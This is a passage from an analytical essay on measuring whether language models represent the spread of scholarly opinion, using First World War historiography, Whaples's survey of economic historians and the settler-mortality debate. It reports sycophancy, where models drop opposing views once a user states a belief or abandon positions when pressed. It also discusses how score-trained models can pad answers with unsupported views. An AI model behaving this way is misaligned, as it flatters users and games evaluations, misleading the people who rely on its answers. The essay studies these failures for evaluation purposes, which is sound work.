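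In a survey of this research, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two formulas for judging such an answer. Let *H* be the set of views that the relevant people support and *M* the set of views in the model's answer. The overlap, *H* ∩ *M*, contains the supported views that the answer includes, and the vertical bars mean "the number of":

Coverage = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H*|

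Validity = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

Coverage is the share of recognised views that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's views that some recognised scholar or source supports.

Suppose that evaluators recognise five interpretations of the origins of the First World War:

- The international system failed, so responsibility was shared (Fay).
- German leaders had planned a war of aggression since 1912 (Fischer).
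- Berlin and Vienna knowingly risked a general war in July 1914 (the milder case against Germany).
- Russia used the crisis to pursue Constantinople and the Straits (McMeekin).
- The crisis grew out of a political culture that leaders in every capital shared (Clark).

A model gives five interpretations. Four are among the five recognised views on the list, but it omits McMeekin's and adds an old conspiracy theory that Freemasons arranged the war. Its coverage, the share of recognised views it includes, is 0.8. Its validity, the share of its own views that are recognised, is also 0.8. The two scores are equal only because the answer and the list contain the same number of views.

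| Answer | Recognised views included | Views given | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four recognised views and the Freemason theory | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Clark's interpretation alone | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| All five recognised views | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All five and five unsupported ones | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including ones nobody supports. The last row shows why coverage should be measured together with validity.

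Coverage also depends on how evaluators divide the field into interpretations. If they treat Fischer's case and the milder case against Germany as one interpretation, the first answer in the table includes three of four, and its coverage falls to 0.75. If they instead keep the five and add a sixth, Schmidt's finding that Poincaré was prepared to risk war, the same answer's coverage falls to 0.67. Evaluators can still compare models fairly on one list, but a coverage of 0.8 means little to someone who hasn't seen the list.

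Making the list also requires some of the judgement this view was meant to avoid. Evaluators do not have to choose between Fischer and Clark, but they do have to decide to leave out the Freemason theory. Holocaust denial is an easy case. The list for "Did the Holocaust happen?" has one entry, so an answer that states the truth scores 1.0 for both coverage and validity, while an answer that adds denial as a second view scores 0.5 for validity. Where only one account deserves recognition, this method works much like scoring against a reference account. Theories with a handful of qualified supporters are harder, because neither formula determines whether they belong on the list.

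### How OvertonBench asks people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the list of views from the public. For their test, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person received three of 60 questions about politics and values, including gun control, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated answers from eight models from 1 to 5 by how well each represented their view.

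A program then put people who had voted alike into groups, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if people in that group rated the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. On gun control the program found six groups, so an answer that covered two of their viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33. A model's overall score was its average over the 60 questions.

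The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 first. That is roughly twice the 0.17 a model would score by satisfying exactly one group on every question. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight answers satisfied its group, the score would rise only to 0.69. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

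The threshold makes the scores look harsher than the ratings behind them, because an answer that a group rates 3.9 gets the same credit as one it rates 1. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also note that people who share a view sometimes disagree about whether an answer represents it, which may be why most models often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

They also compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Among the seven models in both studies, those that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Their explanation is plausible, though seven models are too few to establish a pattern. A vague answer from the political centre can seem neutral while representing hardly anybody. A similar answer in history would be that the causes of the First World War were complex and that many powers share the blame. A student would learn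 neither Fischer's argument nor McMeekin's from it.

Repeating a survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the researchers tried to automate the ratings. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how each participant would rate an answer. On the 15 political questions, the only ones they used for this, the predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. They also gave Gemini what the participant had written and that person's ratings of other answers to the same question, so the method still requires an initial survey.

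### What a version with scholars would require

The public cannot supply the list of rival accounts for a historical question, because most people have no considered view on Russia's mobilisation, and a popular belief about 1914 may have no scholarly support. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided questions that require specialised knowledge. The definition they follow counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it, and only the first criterion suits history.

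Replacing the participants with historians would be difficult. OvertonBench had about 60 people for each question and could assign questions at random, because anyone can have an opinion about gun control. A test of 60 historical questions on the same scale would need about 3,600 sets of ratings, each from someone who knows the subject. Smaller panels produce unstable groups. Of the ten historians who answered the BBC, two each gave an answer that nobody else gave. Each of them would form a group of one, and whether a model covered that view would depend on a single person's rating.

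The raters' task would also have to change. A good answer about 1914 has to include the positions of Fay and Fischer, though both are dead and perhaps no living historian holds exactly their views. Raters would therefore judge whether an answer describes a position fairly, including one they reject. This is arguably a better test anyway, since a historian might feel that an answer represents her because it reaches her conclusion, even if it gets her reasons wrong.

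A cheaper method than using a large panel would be to draft the list of interpretations from published surveys of the literature, such as Mombauer's. A few specialists from different camps could then correct the list and check a sample of the model judge's grades. However, evaluators would not learn how many historians hold each interpretation.

### PluralEval and the user's own opinion

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) builds its list of views from arguments that people had already written down. Its method, PluralEval, uses about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts. It splits the comments into single-point claims, groups those that make the same point and summarises each group. A model judge then checks which summaries an answer expresses. The answer is scored on recall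 and precision, the search engineers' terms for coverage and validity.

Splitting views into claims would suit historical arguments well. McMeekin, for example, agrees with Hastings that the war depended on the blank cheque but assigns the blame differently. A grader who compared only their overall positions would miss that they share a premise and differ over what follows from it, which is what a student needs to understand.

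The weak point is the matching. When reviewers asked how reliable the matching was, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, and most of its errors were lenient: it accepted a subtly different opinion on the same topic. They reply that this affects all models alike, so comparisons between models still hold. But it would inflate every coverage score, and disputes in history are often entirely about such subtle differences. A lenient judge could confuse "Germany planned the war" with "Germany knowingly risked a war", but Fischer and his critics argued about the difference between those two claims.

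The main finding is that coverage fell systematically when users revealed what they believed, because models left out opposing views. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. The models also became worse at judging which opinions were popular. In one check with GPT-4.1, accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt contained a belief.

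If models behave the same way with history, someone who writes "I've always thought Russia started the war, can you explain why?" would read less about the roles of Germany and Austria-Hungary than someone who asks what caused it, so the people who most need the other accounts would see the fewest. A test of coverage should therefore ask each question neutrally and again with a stated belief for each side, then report the difference. It should also score each answer separately. One reviewer objected that PluralEval pools the views from several answers to the same prompt, while a real user normally sees only one.

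Covering the rival accounts in a first answer is also only part of what a user needs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) requires a model in a pluralistic conversation to mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence, and change its position only for a good reason. A model could list all five interpretations of 1914, then abandon four as soon as the user insisted on the fifth. It would still get a perfect coverage score if the evaluator scored only the first reply.

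### Long lists and missing weights

Adding a view to an answer can never lower its coverage, because the number of recognised views on the list is fixed and the number included in the answer can only rise or stay the same. If coverage is the only goal, a model should therefore list every view it can produce.

Measuring validity is meant to discourage this, but it may not do enough. Evaluators often combine validity and coverage into a single number called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the earlier table, the answer with five recognised and five unsupported interpretations gets an F1 of 0.67, twice the 0.33 for the accurate summary of Clark's book. Evaluators who find that unacceptable can require a minimum validity before they give any credit for coverage.

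The problem grows when developers train models on the score. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a set of reference perspectives on everyday moral situations. One model with three billion parameters rose from 16.6 to 46.7 on an automated measure of how well its answers matched the references. Fu, Son and Bogunovic allowed each reference only one match, because simple matching let several similar sentences count towards the same reference, and they added a reward for making the perspectives distinct. But no part of their reward falls when a model adds a distinct perspective that nobody holds. If the same reward were used in a history course, including the Freemason theory would not lower a model's reward.

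Counting the views is also unreliable. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test that draws on structured online debates and Reddit discussions, found that current models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A careless judge could count McMeekin's concession about the blank cheque as a separate argument for blaming Germany. Long, repetitive answers would benefit most from such mistakes.

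Even a list with no errors can create false balance among respectable views, and coverage misses this because it gives every account the same value. An answer could state all five interpretations of 1914 accurately and give each equal space and confidence. It would score 1.0 on both measures, even though few historians accept that Germany had planned the war since 1912 and many accept that it took a reckless risk.

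Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of their score that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. In their gun-control example, about 61% and 5% of participants hold the two viewpoints that the answer covers, so weighting raises its score from 0.33 to 0.66. Weighting the views of the BBC's ten historians in the same way can reverse the ranking of two answers. An answer that covers "Austria-Hungary and Germany" and "Germany" includes only two of the five views, but six of the ten historians hold them, so weighting raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6. An answer that covers only the other three views drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

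In the early 1960s, a score that weighted omissions by how many historians held each view would have barely penalized a model for leaving out Fischer, although his work went on to change how historians saw the war. Such a score also doesn't measure whether an answer tells readers which views are common and which are rare. To weight omissions or check for this in answers about 1914, evaluators would need to know how many historians now hold each interpretation, and a panel of ten is too small to establish that.

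## What surveys show about how scholars divide

Scholars often write that "most historians" hold some view, but few have counted how many do. Robert Whaples, an economist at Wake Forest University, tried to count for American economic history. In *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?* (1995), he argues that claims of consensus are usually guesses, because nobody systematically observes what the "large, often silent, body of scholars" believes after weighing the evidence.

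### Forty propositions on American economic history

Whaples mailed a questionnaire to 178 randomly chosen members of the Economic History Association who taught in the United States. Of these, 90 were economists and 88 were historians, classified by doctorate or department. About 85 replied, a response rate of 48% (51% for economists and 44% for historians). The questionnaire contained 40 propositions, most of them from readings that often appeared on university syllabuses. For each one, respondents could generally agree, agree with provisos or generally disagree.

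Whaples counted a consensus against a proposition if at least two-thirds of respondents disagreed with it, and a consensus in favour if no more than one-third did. Agreement with provisos therefore counts as agreement. For each of six propositions, the table gives the percentages of respondents who agreed, agreed with provisos and disagreed, in that order. Because of rounding, some sets of percentages do not add up to 100.

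| Proposition | Economists | Historians |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery was economically moribund on the eve of the Civil War | 0 / 2 / 98 | 3 / 3 / 95 |
| Slave farming was considerably more efficient than free farming in the South | 48 / 24 / 28 | 30 / 35 / 35 |
| Slaves' material conditions compared favourably with those of free industrial workers | 23 / 35 / 42 | 22 / 19 / 58 |
| After the Civil War, economic competition among whites helped protect Black southerners from coercion | 26 / 40 / 34 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
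| Monetary forces were the primary cause of the Great Depression | 14 / 33 / 52 | 17 / 17 / 66 |
| New Deal policies, taken as a whole, lengthened and deepened the Great Depression | 27 / 22 / 51 | 6 / 21 / 74 |

Almost everyone in both groups rejected the claim that slavery was dying out economically when the Civil War began, so a test could safely have treated that claim as false. The historians reached a consensus against the proposition about the New Deal, while the economists split almost evenly. The two groups differed most on the claim that competition protected Black southerners, which two-thirds of the economists accepted and 78% of the historians rejected. Whaples attributes gaps like this one to economists' greater faith in competitive markets.

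The two-thirds rule makes small differences look large. About 37 historians answered the question on the efficiency of slave farming, and about 13 of them disagreed. If one of the 13 had agreed with provisos instead, the result would have changed from no consensus to a consensus in favour.

The rule also hides how much respondents hedged. Under it, there is a consensus that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had enough power to cut the Depression short, although only 32% of economists and 31% of historians agreed outright. Those who agreed with provisos were not asked to specify them.

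The percentages also don't show how scholars divide among rival explanations. Three of the propositions gave different reasons for the farmers' protests in the Midwest between 1870 and 1900. Among historians, 70% accepted, at least with provisos, that farmers were reacting to the commercialisation of agriculture, 95% to price movements, and 71% to their own worsening economic position. These figures add up to 236% because a historian could accept all three explanations. Whaples would have had to ask which explanation mattered most to get shares that add up to 100%.

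These opinions all date from the 1990s, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Economists have, however, repeated the one that Whaples used as his model. Marginal Revolution's *The new consensus of economists is further to the left* (2022) reports that Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez compared four decades of answers from members of the American Economic Association and found that agreement had grown on many propositions, especially on fiscal policy (government spending and taxation). Economic historians may have changed their minds about the New Deal over the same period, but a survey of economists in general cannot show that.

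### A later survey of historians

The Council on Foreign Relations describes a larger and more recent poll in *The Survey*. In October and November 2023, 360 members of the Society for Historians of American Foreign Relations chose from a list of 120 US foreign policy decisions the ten that had done most to advance the country's interests and values and the ten that had done most to harm them. The organisers drew 543 candidate decisions from ten textbooks and cut them to 164. A committee of twelve historians then settled the final list.

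In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Survey Results* (2026), 283 historians put the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, among the best decisions and none put it among the worst. Four put the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the best and 275 put it among the worst. Other decisions divided the historians. The Truman Doctrine, the 1947 commitment to support countries under communist pressure, was listed among the best by 38 and among the worst by 23. NATO expansion was listed among the best by 28 and among the worst by 41. These counts are safer to use than the published percentages, because the percentages imply 313 responses while the organisers received 346 lists of best decisions and 331 of worst.

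Most respondents put the Truman Doctrine on neither list. They may have approved of it, disapproved of it, or thought other decisions mattered more. A vote for ten favourites measures how prominent a decision is as well as what historians think of it, so 38 to 23 is not the balance of opinion on the Truman Doctrine, though an evaluator could easily read it that way.

The historians also voted without giving reasons. Duck of Minerva's *The Best and Worst of U.S. Foreign Policy(?)* (2026) calls it striking that the same historians praised the Louisiana Purchase, which added vast inhabited territories to the country, and condemned the Indian Removal Act. A historian could defend both judgements, but the results do not show how these respondents would.

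### The dispute over settler mortality

In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked about a single dispute in much more detail. In 2001 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that institutions such as secure property rights make countries richer. Comparing rich and poor countries cannot establish this, because wealth may also improve institutions. The economists therefore needed an instrumental variable, here something that influenced institutions and affected today's incomes only through them. They chose the death rates of Europeans in the colonies. They argued that more Europeans settled where they were more likely to survive, and that these settlers set up better institutions, which lasted.

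David Albouy, another economist, objected in 2012 that the death rates were unreliable. The three economists had no figures for 36 of their 64 countries and had filled the gaps with rates from places they thought had similar diseases. They had apparently applied rates from western Mali to six other countries, including Angola and Uganda. Other figures came from soldiers on campaign or African labourers, whose risks differed from those of settlers. When Albouy dropped the 36 countries and adjusted for the different kinds of source, the link between mortality and institutions was no longer statistically significant in most versions of the analysis.

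Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that the evidence for the countries he had dropped was good. They also argued that his result depended largely on the Gambia, where the recorded death rate was extremely high. Without the Gambia, their estimates were close to the original ones even for his smaller set of countries. As in the debate over 1914, the dispute is largely about how far to trust imperfect records, and no independent source can settle it.

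Buchner and colleagues invited 3,022 scholars, most of whom had cited one of the three articles in the exchange in their own papers. Of these, 309 (10.2%) responded, and another 43 respondents came from the mailing lists of two professional networks, for a total of 352. Respondents read short, neutral summaries of the articles, then placed themselves on a scale from −10 (full agreement with the original authors) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy).

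Of the 347 respondents who gave a final verdict, 38% favoured the original authors, 51% favoured Albouy and 11% were neutral. The average was 0.76, a slight lean towards Albouy, but answers were spread across the whole scale. The survey closed in May 2024, and that October the original authors won the Nobel prize in economics. The presentation speech credited them with "solid evidence" that institutions cause prosperity. A reference account based on the speech would have misrepresented expert opinion.

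Respondents agreed far more about the general claim that institutions matter for development than about the argument from settler mortality. A test with questions only about the general claim would miss the dispute over settler mortality.

### Who counts as an expert

Citing a famous article is weak evidence that someone has followed the debate about it. Respondents generally knew the 2001 article, but far fewer knew Albouy's criticism or the reply. Those who knew the criticism better tended to side with Albouy, and those who knew the reply better tended to side with the original authors. The articles may have persuaded their readers, or readers may have chosen the side they already favoured. In simple comparisons, senior scholars also leaned more towards Albouy. A panel limited to senior scholars, or to people who had read all three articles, might therefore have given a different result.

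Whaples's results depend on similar choices. He sampled economists and historians in nearly equal numbers, although the association had 427 members teaching in US departments of economics, business and related fields and only 165 in history departments. Among historians, 74% disagreed that the New Deal made the Depression longer and deeper, compared with 51% of economists. The combined share is about 63% if the two groups are weighted equally and 57% if they are weighted by membership. Only the first figure counts as a consensus under his rule.

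The boundary is even harder to draw in New Testament studies. In *How do we know what most scholars think*, on The Ehrman Blog, Bart Ehrman says he knows what most "critical scholars" believe because he knows the people who teach the subject across North America. He adds that most evangelical scholars trained at conservative institutions and associate most closely with other evangelicals. The majority view could depend on whether those scholars count as "critical".

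Informal impressions of a field can still be accurate. When Buchner and colleagues asked respondents to predict how other experts would rate the articles' conclusions, the predictions came close to the actual ratings. Asking a few well-connected specialists to estimate how opinion is divided may therefore be an easy way to check a survey, provided they are familiar with more than one camp.

### Non-response, wording and place

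People who ignore a questionnaire may think differently from those who answer it. Whaples knew of no reason to expect this in his survey, but Buchner and colleagues accept that critics of the original authors may have been keener to reply to theirs. Only 10.2% of the scholars they invited responded, and 51% of those favoured Albouy. His support among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if no non-respondents agreed with him, to 95%, if all of them did. The same calculation for Whaples's historians on the New Deal, allowing for those who skipped the question, puts disagreement between 28% and 90%. The true figures are very unlikely to be at either extreme, but a higher response rate would narrow the range considerably.

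The wording of the New Deal proposition also makes the answers hard to interpret. A respondent who thought that New Deal policies had lengthened the Depression without deepening it could reasonably have chosen "agree with provisos" or "disagree". Respondents who disagreed did not necessarily believe that the New Deal ended the Depression, so a model would be wrong to report the 74% as support for that belief.

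Whaples found a clearer effect when he compared his results with another survey from about the same time. The economist Peter Temin had argued that the financial crisis of the 1830s came from events largely beyond President Andrew Jackson's control. Only 13% of the economists and 3% of the historians Whaples surveyed disagreed with this claim. David Whitten, who ran the other survey, asked teachers whether they presented Temin's analysis as the explanation of the 1837 collapse and rejected the older account. Economists answered yes by 21 to 20, and historians answered no by 12 to 4.

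Whaples suggests that his question covered a narrower part of Temin's thesis and that the two surveys reached different people. He adds that scholars who combined the two accounts may have accepted his proposition with provisos. Other answers in Whitten's survey support this, since 29 of 41 economists and 12 of 17 historians said they taught a synthesis of the two accounts.

Two surveys on the letters of Paul in the New Testament differ in wording, place and time, so the effects of these differences are hard to separate. In 2011 Paul Foster asked about 109 scholars at a British conference who wrote each letter. In November 2024 Bruce Longenecker and Zen Hess asked 153 scholars at an American conference whether Paul was significantly involved, somewhat involved or not involved in each letter. Respondents could also say they were unsure.

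About 65% of respondents to a 2024 survey thought Paul had been involved in Ephesians, a letter whose authorship scholars have long disputed. The Sacred Page's *The 2024 Survey of Pauline Scholars* (2024) calls this surprising and describes Foster's results as closer to what one would expect. It attributes the difference to who responded and says the wording probably mattered little.

The wording probably did matter for Ephesians. B. J. Oropeza, in Patheos' *Which Letters of Paul did Paul Really Write?*, notes that the letter gets a majority for Paul's authorship only if "somewhat involved" counts as a yes. A scholar who thinks that one of Paul's colleagues wrote it from his ideas could choose that answer and still tell Foster that Paul did not write it. Oropeza also suspects that European scholars would be more sceptical than the mostly American respondents. Similarly, a survey on the origins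 of the First World War that sampled only one country could not show how historians divide internationally.

### Reading positions out of publications

Surveys take months and can reach only living historians. Evaluators could instead have a language model read the literature and record which position each work supports. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, using the literature on high-temperature superconductors. These materials carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than the conventional theory can explain, and physicists still disagree about why.

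The researchers collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited 10% from each year. A program grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored each abstract from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive) for each mechanism, using about 25 examples that specialists had prepared. Only 5,446 papers scored above zero for any mechanism, and those papers supported 1.79 mechanisms on average.

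Adding up the scores shows how support in the literature has shifted, for example after the discovery of a new family of materials. Cheng and colleagues also tried giving some papers more weight, using this formula:

*O\** = *Z* × *O* × *C* × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − *t*))

Here *O* is the paper's original score for a mechanism, *C* is the paper's citation count, *t* is the year each of its techniques first appeared, and *Z* is a constant that sets the scale. The average is over the paper's techniques. A technique from 2000 counts about 12 times as much as one from 1950. The weighting raised apparent support for one mechanism, charge-density-wave fluctuation, in the copper-based materials that dominate the literature.

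Preferring recent techniques may make sense in physics, where new instruments can reveal what older ones missed, but in history it would mean giving less credit to a careful reading of diplomatic documents because the method is old.

Cheng and colleagues tested the model's scores on 50 randomly chosen papers. Rewording the instructions or the abstracts changed the scores little, while switching models made the largest difference. All the models came from OpenAI, so the test could have missed errors they share. The researchers also found that many of the patterns matched what specialists already knew. But they did not compare the results with a survey of physicists, so it is unclear how closely the scores match physicists' views.

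The settler mortality dispute is a good reason for caution about using citations to measure which side scholars support. Buchner and colleagues identified 2,493 scholars who had cited the original article and 58 who had cited Albouy's criticism, a ratio of 43 to 1. Yet more of the experts they surveyed sided with Albouy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish supportive citations from critical ones.

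Scoring the position each paper takes, without weighting by citations, avoids that mistake but creates others. A scholar with ten papers counts ten times, while one who knows the literature but has published nothing on the subject does not count at all. Scholars also have little reason to write new articles defending a point that nobody disputes. Nearly all of Whaples's respondents rejected the idea that slavery was economically moribund, but a count of recent articles might find few that argue against it. The count would also include opinions that scholars have since abandoned.

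History would be harder to process than physics because many of its main arguments appear in books and in several languages, and a summary can hide the author's emphasis. For example, a model that read only McMeekin's short answer to the BBC would miss his emphasis on Russia and place him with the historians who spread the blame evenly.

This method is therefore better for identifying positions than for counting how many historians hold them. To use it for counting, evaluators should count each historian once, based on that person's latest work on the question. They could then ask a sample of living historians whether the model had described their positions correctly and whether they still held them. The sample would still exclude anyone who had never published on the question, but it would show how often the model misread its sources and how often historians had changed their minds.

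## The view that answers should match the distribution of scholarly opinion

On this view, when historians disagree, a good answer conveys whether most, many or few specialists hold each interpretation, since a list of interpretations doesn't show how much support each one has. An answer about the outbreak of war in 1914 should therefore make clear that far fewer historians accept Fischer's claim that Germany planned the war than accept the milder case against Germany. A student can't easily work this out for herself, because she would have to know the field well enough to tell which books specialists find convincing.

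Evaluators can score how well an answer matches scholarly opinion without deciding which scholars are right. Given the survey on settler mortality, for example, a model that tells users that experts broadly accept the original argument is wrong about the experts, even if the argument is correct. Fringe theories need no special rule. If no specialist holds that Freemasons arranged the First World War, any specialist support the answer attributes to that theory counts as an error.

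A majority of specialists can be wrong, but reporting that most historians reject a claim is different from saying that it is false. A model can present the minority's case in full and still identify it as a minority view. The greater difficulty is deciding what a model's percentages refer to.

### Confidence, estimated shares and repeated answers

One of Whaples's propositions was that New Deal policies, taken as a whole, lengthened and deepened the Great Depression. Suppose an evaluator attaches the number 70% to a model's rejection of this claim. The number could mean any of three things:

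- The model is 70% confident that the claim is false.
- It estimates that 70% of historians reject the claim.
- It rejects the claim in 70 of 100 replies to the same question.

These quantities can differ widely. A model might weigh the minority's evidence heavily and assign only a 40% probability to the claim being false, while correctly estimating that about three-quarters of historians reject it. It might also reject the claim in all 100 replies because it always gives its most likely answer.

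Researchers have often used one set of probabilities for the first two purposes. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that an even spread is then ambiguous, since it could mean that people find every answer plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. They recommend that models represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A user needs to know whether the model's answer means "historians are evenly divided" or "I don't know how historians are divided."

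The spread of a model's repeated answers is a poor substitute for an estimate of scholars' views. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compares how much models vary across prompts with how much experts vary when both label human values in ethnographic material. The best match was a moderate correlation of 0.457, from a Qwen model. A DeepSeek model varied about as much as the experts overall, but not on the same values. Disagreement between different models may be more useful. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed much more about texts that also divided human coders. An evaluator could use this disagreement to find questions that may be contested, but not to estimate how many scholars are on each side.

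### Why calibration has no fixed target

A model's confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Checking this requires knowing which answers are correct. When people disagree, evaluators often treat the majority's answer as correct, and *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this fails.

A model whose probabilities exactly matched how historians divide on every question would give 73% to rejecting the New Deal claim, and the evaluator would mark this correct because most historians reject it. The model's top answer would always be the majority's, so its accuracy would be 100%. Its average confidence would be much lower, so it would look badly underconfident. It could improve its calibration only by giving 100% to every top answer, which would misrepresent what historians think.

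Baan and colleagues demonstrated this with sentence pairs that 100 people had each sorted into three categories. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A hypothetical model whose probabilities exactly matched the human proportions had an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of the language model RoBERTa. They then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Its calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its predictions matched those proportions almost exactly than before.

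One solution is to judge a model's confidence against a randomly chosen expert instead of the majority. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a model calibrated if, when it is 70% confident in an answer, such an expert has a 70% chance of giving the same answer. Their small simulation included a group of ambiguous items on which 70% of labels favoured one category. Temperature scaling based on the majority label cut the calibration error against that label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

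Scoring a model against the view of a randomly drawn expert again gives calibration a definite target, but that target is the share of experts who hold a view, not the truth. A model calibrated this way could accurately reflect what historians believe and still be wrong about the past if they are mistaken.

### Three measures of distance

To score an estimate of scholars' views, evaluators need to measure how far it is from the real proportions. Let *p*ₖ be the share of scholars who give answer *k*, and *f*ₖ the share that the model forecasts.

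Total variation distance is the easiest measure to interpret. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. A distance of 0.19 means 19% of the scholars would have to change their answers for the forecast to be right.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *m*ₖ = (*f*ₖ + *p*ₖ)/2:

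JS = ½ Σ *f*ₖ log₂(*f*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

A term multiplied by a share of zero counts as zero. This measure also runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on the ratios between shares as well as the differences. Forecasting 0% for a view that 6% of scholars hold is therefore a larger error than forecasting 67% for a view that 73% hold.

The Brier score needs only one scholar's answer. The evaluator sets *y*ₖ to 1 for the answer the scholar gives and to 0 for the others, then adds up the squared errors:

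Brier = Σ (*f*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

Lower is better. If the scholar gives answer *j*, multiplying this out gives Σ*f*ₖ² − 2*f*ⱼ + 1. A randomly drawn scholar gives answer *j* with probability *p*ⱼ, so the expected score is Σ*f*ₖ² − 2Σ*f*ₖ*p*ₖ + 1. Adding and subtracting Σ*p*ₖ² turns this into:

Expected Brier = Σ (*f*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² + (1 − Σ*p*ₖ²)

The first part is the squared distance between the forecast and the scholars' shares, and it is zero only when they match. The second part is the probability that two scholars, drawn independently at random, would give different answers, and no forecast can score below it. Questions that divide scholars more therefore produce worse scores even for a perfect model, so evaluators should compare models on the same questions or subtract the second part.

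Because the floor is the same for every model, evaluators could in principle rank models by asking one randomly chosen historian per question, given enough questions. Tao and colleagues similarly found that one label per item worked as well as the full distribution for correcting models' confidence.

Total variation distance cannot be used this way. By this measure, a forecast's distance from a single scholar's answer is 1 − *f*ⱼ, and the average distance is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on the most common answer. When historians are split, a model would therefore score better by forecasting unanimity than by forecasting the actual split.

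### The New Deal question, scored against two panels

Whaples's results for the New Deal proposition are a convenient test case. Among historians, 6% agreed, 21% agreed with provisos and 74% disagreed, while the corresponding shares for economists were 27%, 22% and 51%. The calculations below rescale the historians' rounded shares to add up to one.

The table compares a specific forecast, a uniform forecast, and one that puts all the probability on disagreement, as an answer key based on the majority would.

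| Forecast: agree / provisos / disagree | TV, historians | TV, economists | JS, historians | JS, economists | Expected Brier, historians | Expected Brier, economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| One-third each | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.149 | 0.303 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

The specific forecast scores far better than the uniform one against the historians but worse on all three measures against the economists, even though the forecasts are the same. The lowest achievable Brier score is 0.42 for the historians and 0.62 for the economists, so most of the difference between a model's scores on the two panels may come from how divided the panels are.

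The choice of measure also affects which forecast is closer to the historians. The unanimous forecast is closer than the uniform one under total variation distance and the Brier score, but slightly further away under Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is because the unanimous forecast gives no weight to two answers that some historians chose.

None of these measures accounts for the order of the answers, so changing a historian's answer from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as changing it to "agree with provisos". Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale each answer moves. If each step counts as one, the uniform forecast is 0.24 from the economists' answers and the specific one is 0.36, a much clearer difference than total variation distance shows.

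Small panels add sampling error. Whaples reports that 89% of the responding economists and 87% of the responding historians answered this item, which works out at about 41 and 34 people. For a panel of *n* people drawn at random from a large field, the average total variation distance between the panel and the field is roughly:

½ Σ √(2*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/(π*n*))

This comes to about 0.07 for the historians and 0.08 for the economists. The specific forecast's distance of 0.04 from the historians is therefore no worse than a perfect forecast of the whole field would typically get. The specific and uniform forecasts differ by 0.01 on the economists, which is far too little to mean anything, so it is safer to conclude that a forecast with a large lead on one panel has no lead on the other. If historians divide in these proportions, a panel would need about 470 respondents to bring the average error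 down to 0.02. For a panel like the BBC's ten historians, the average error is more than 0.2.

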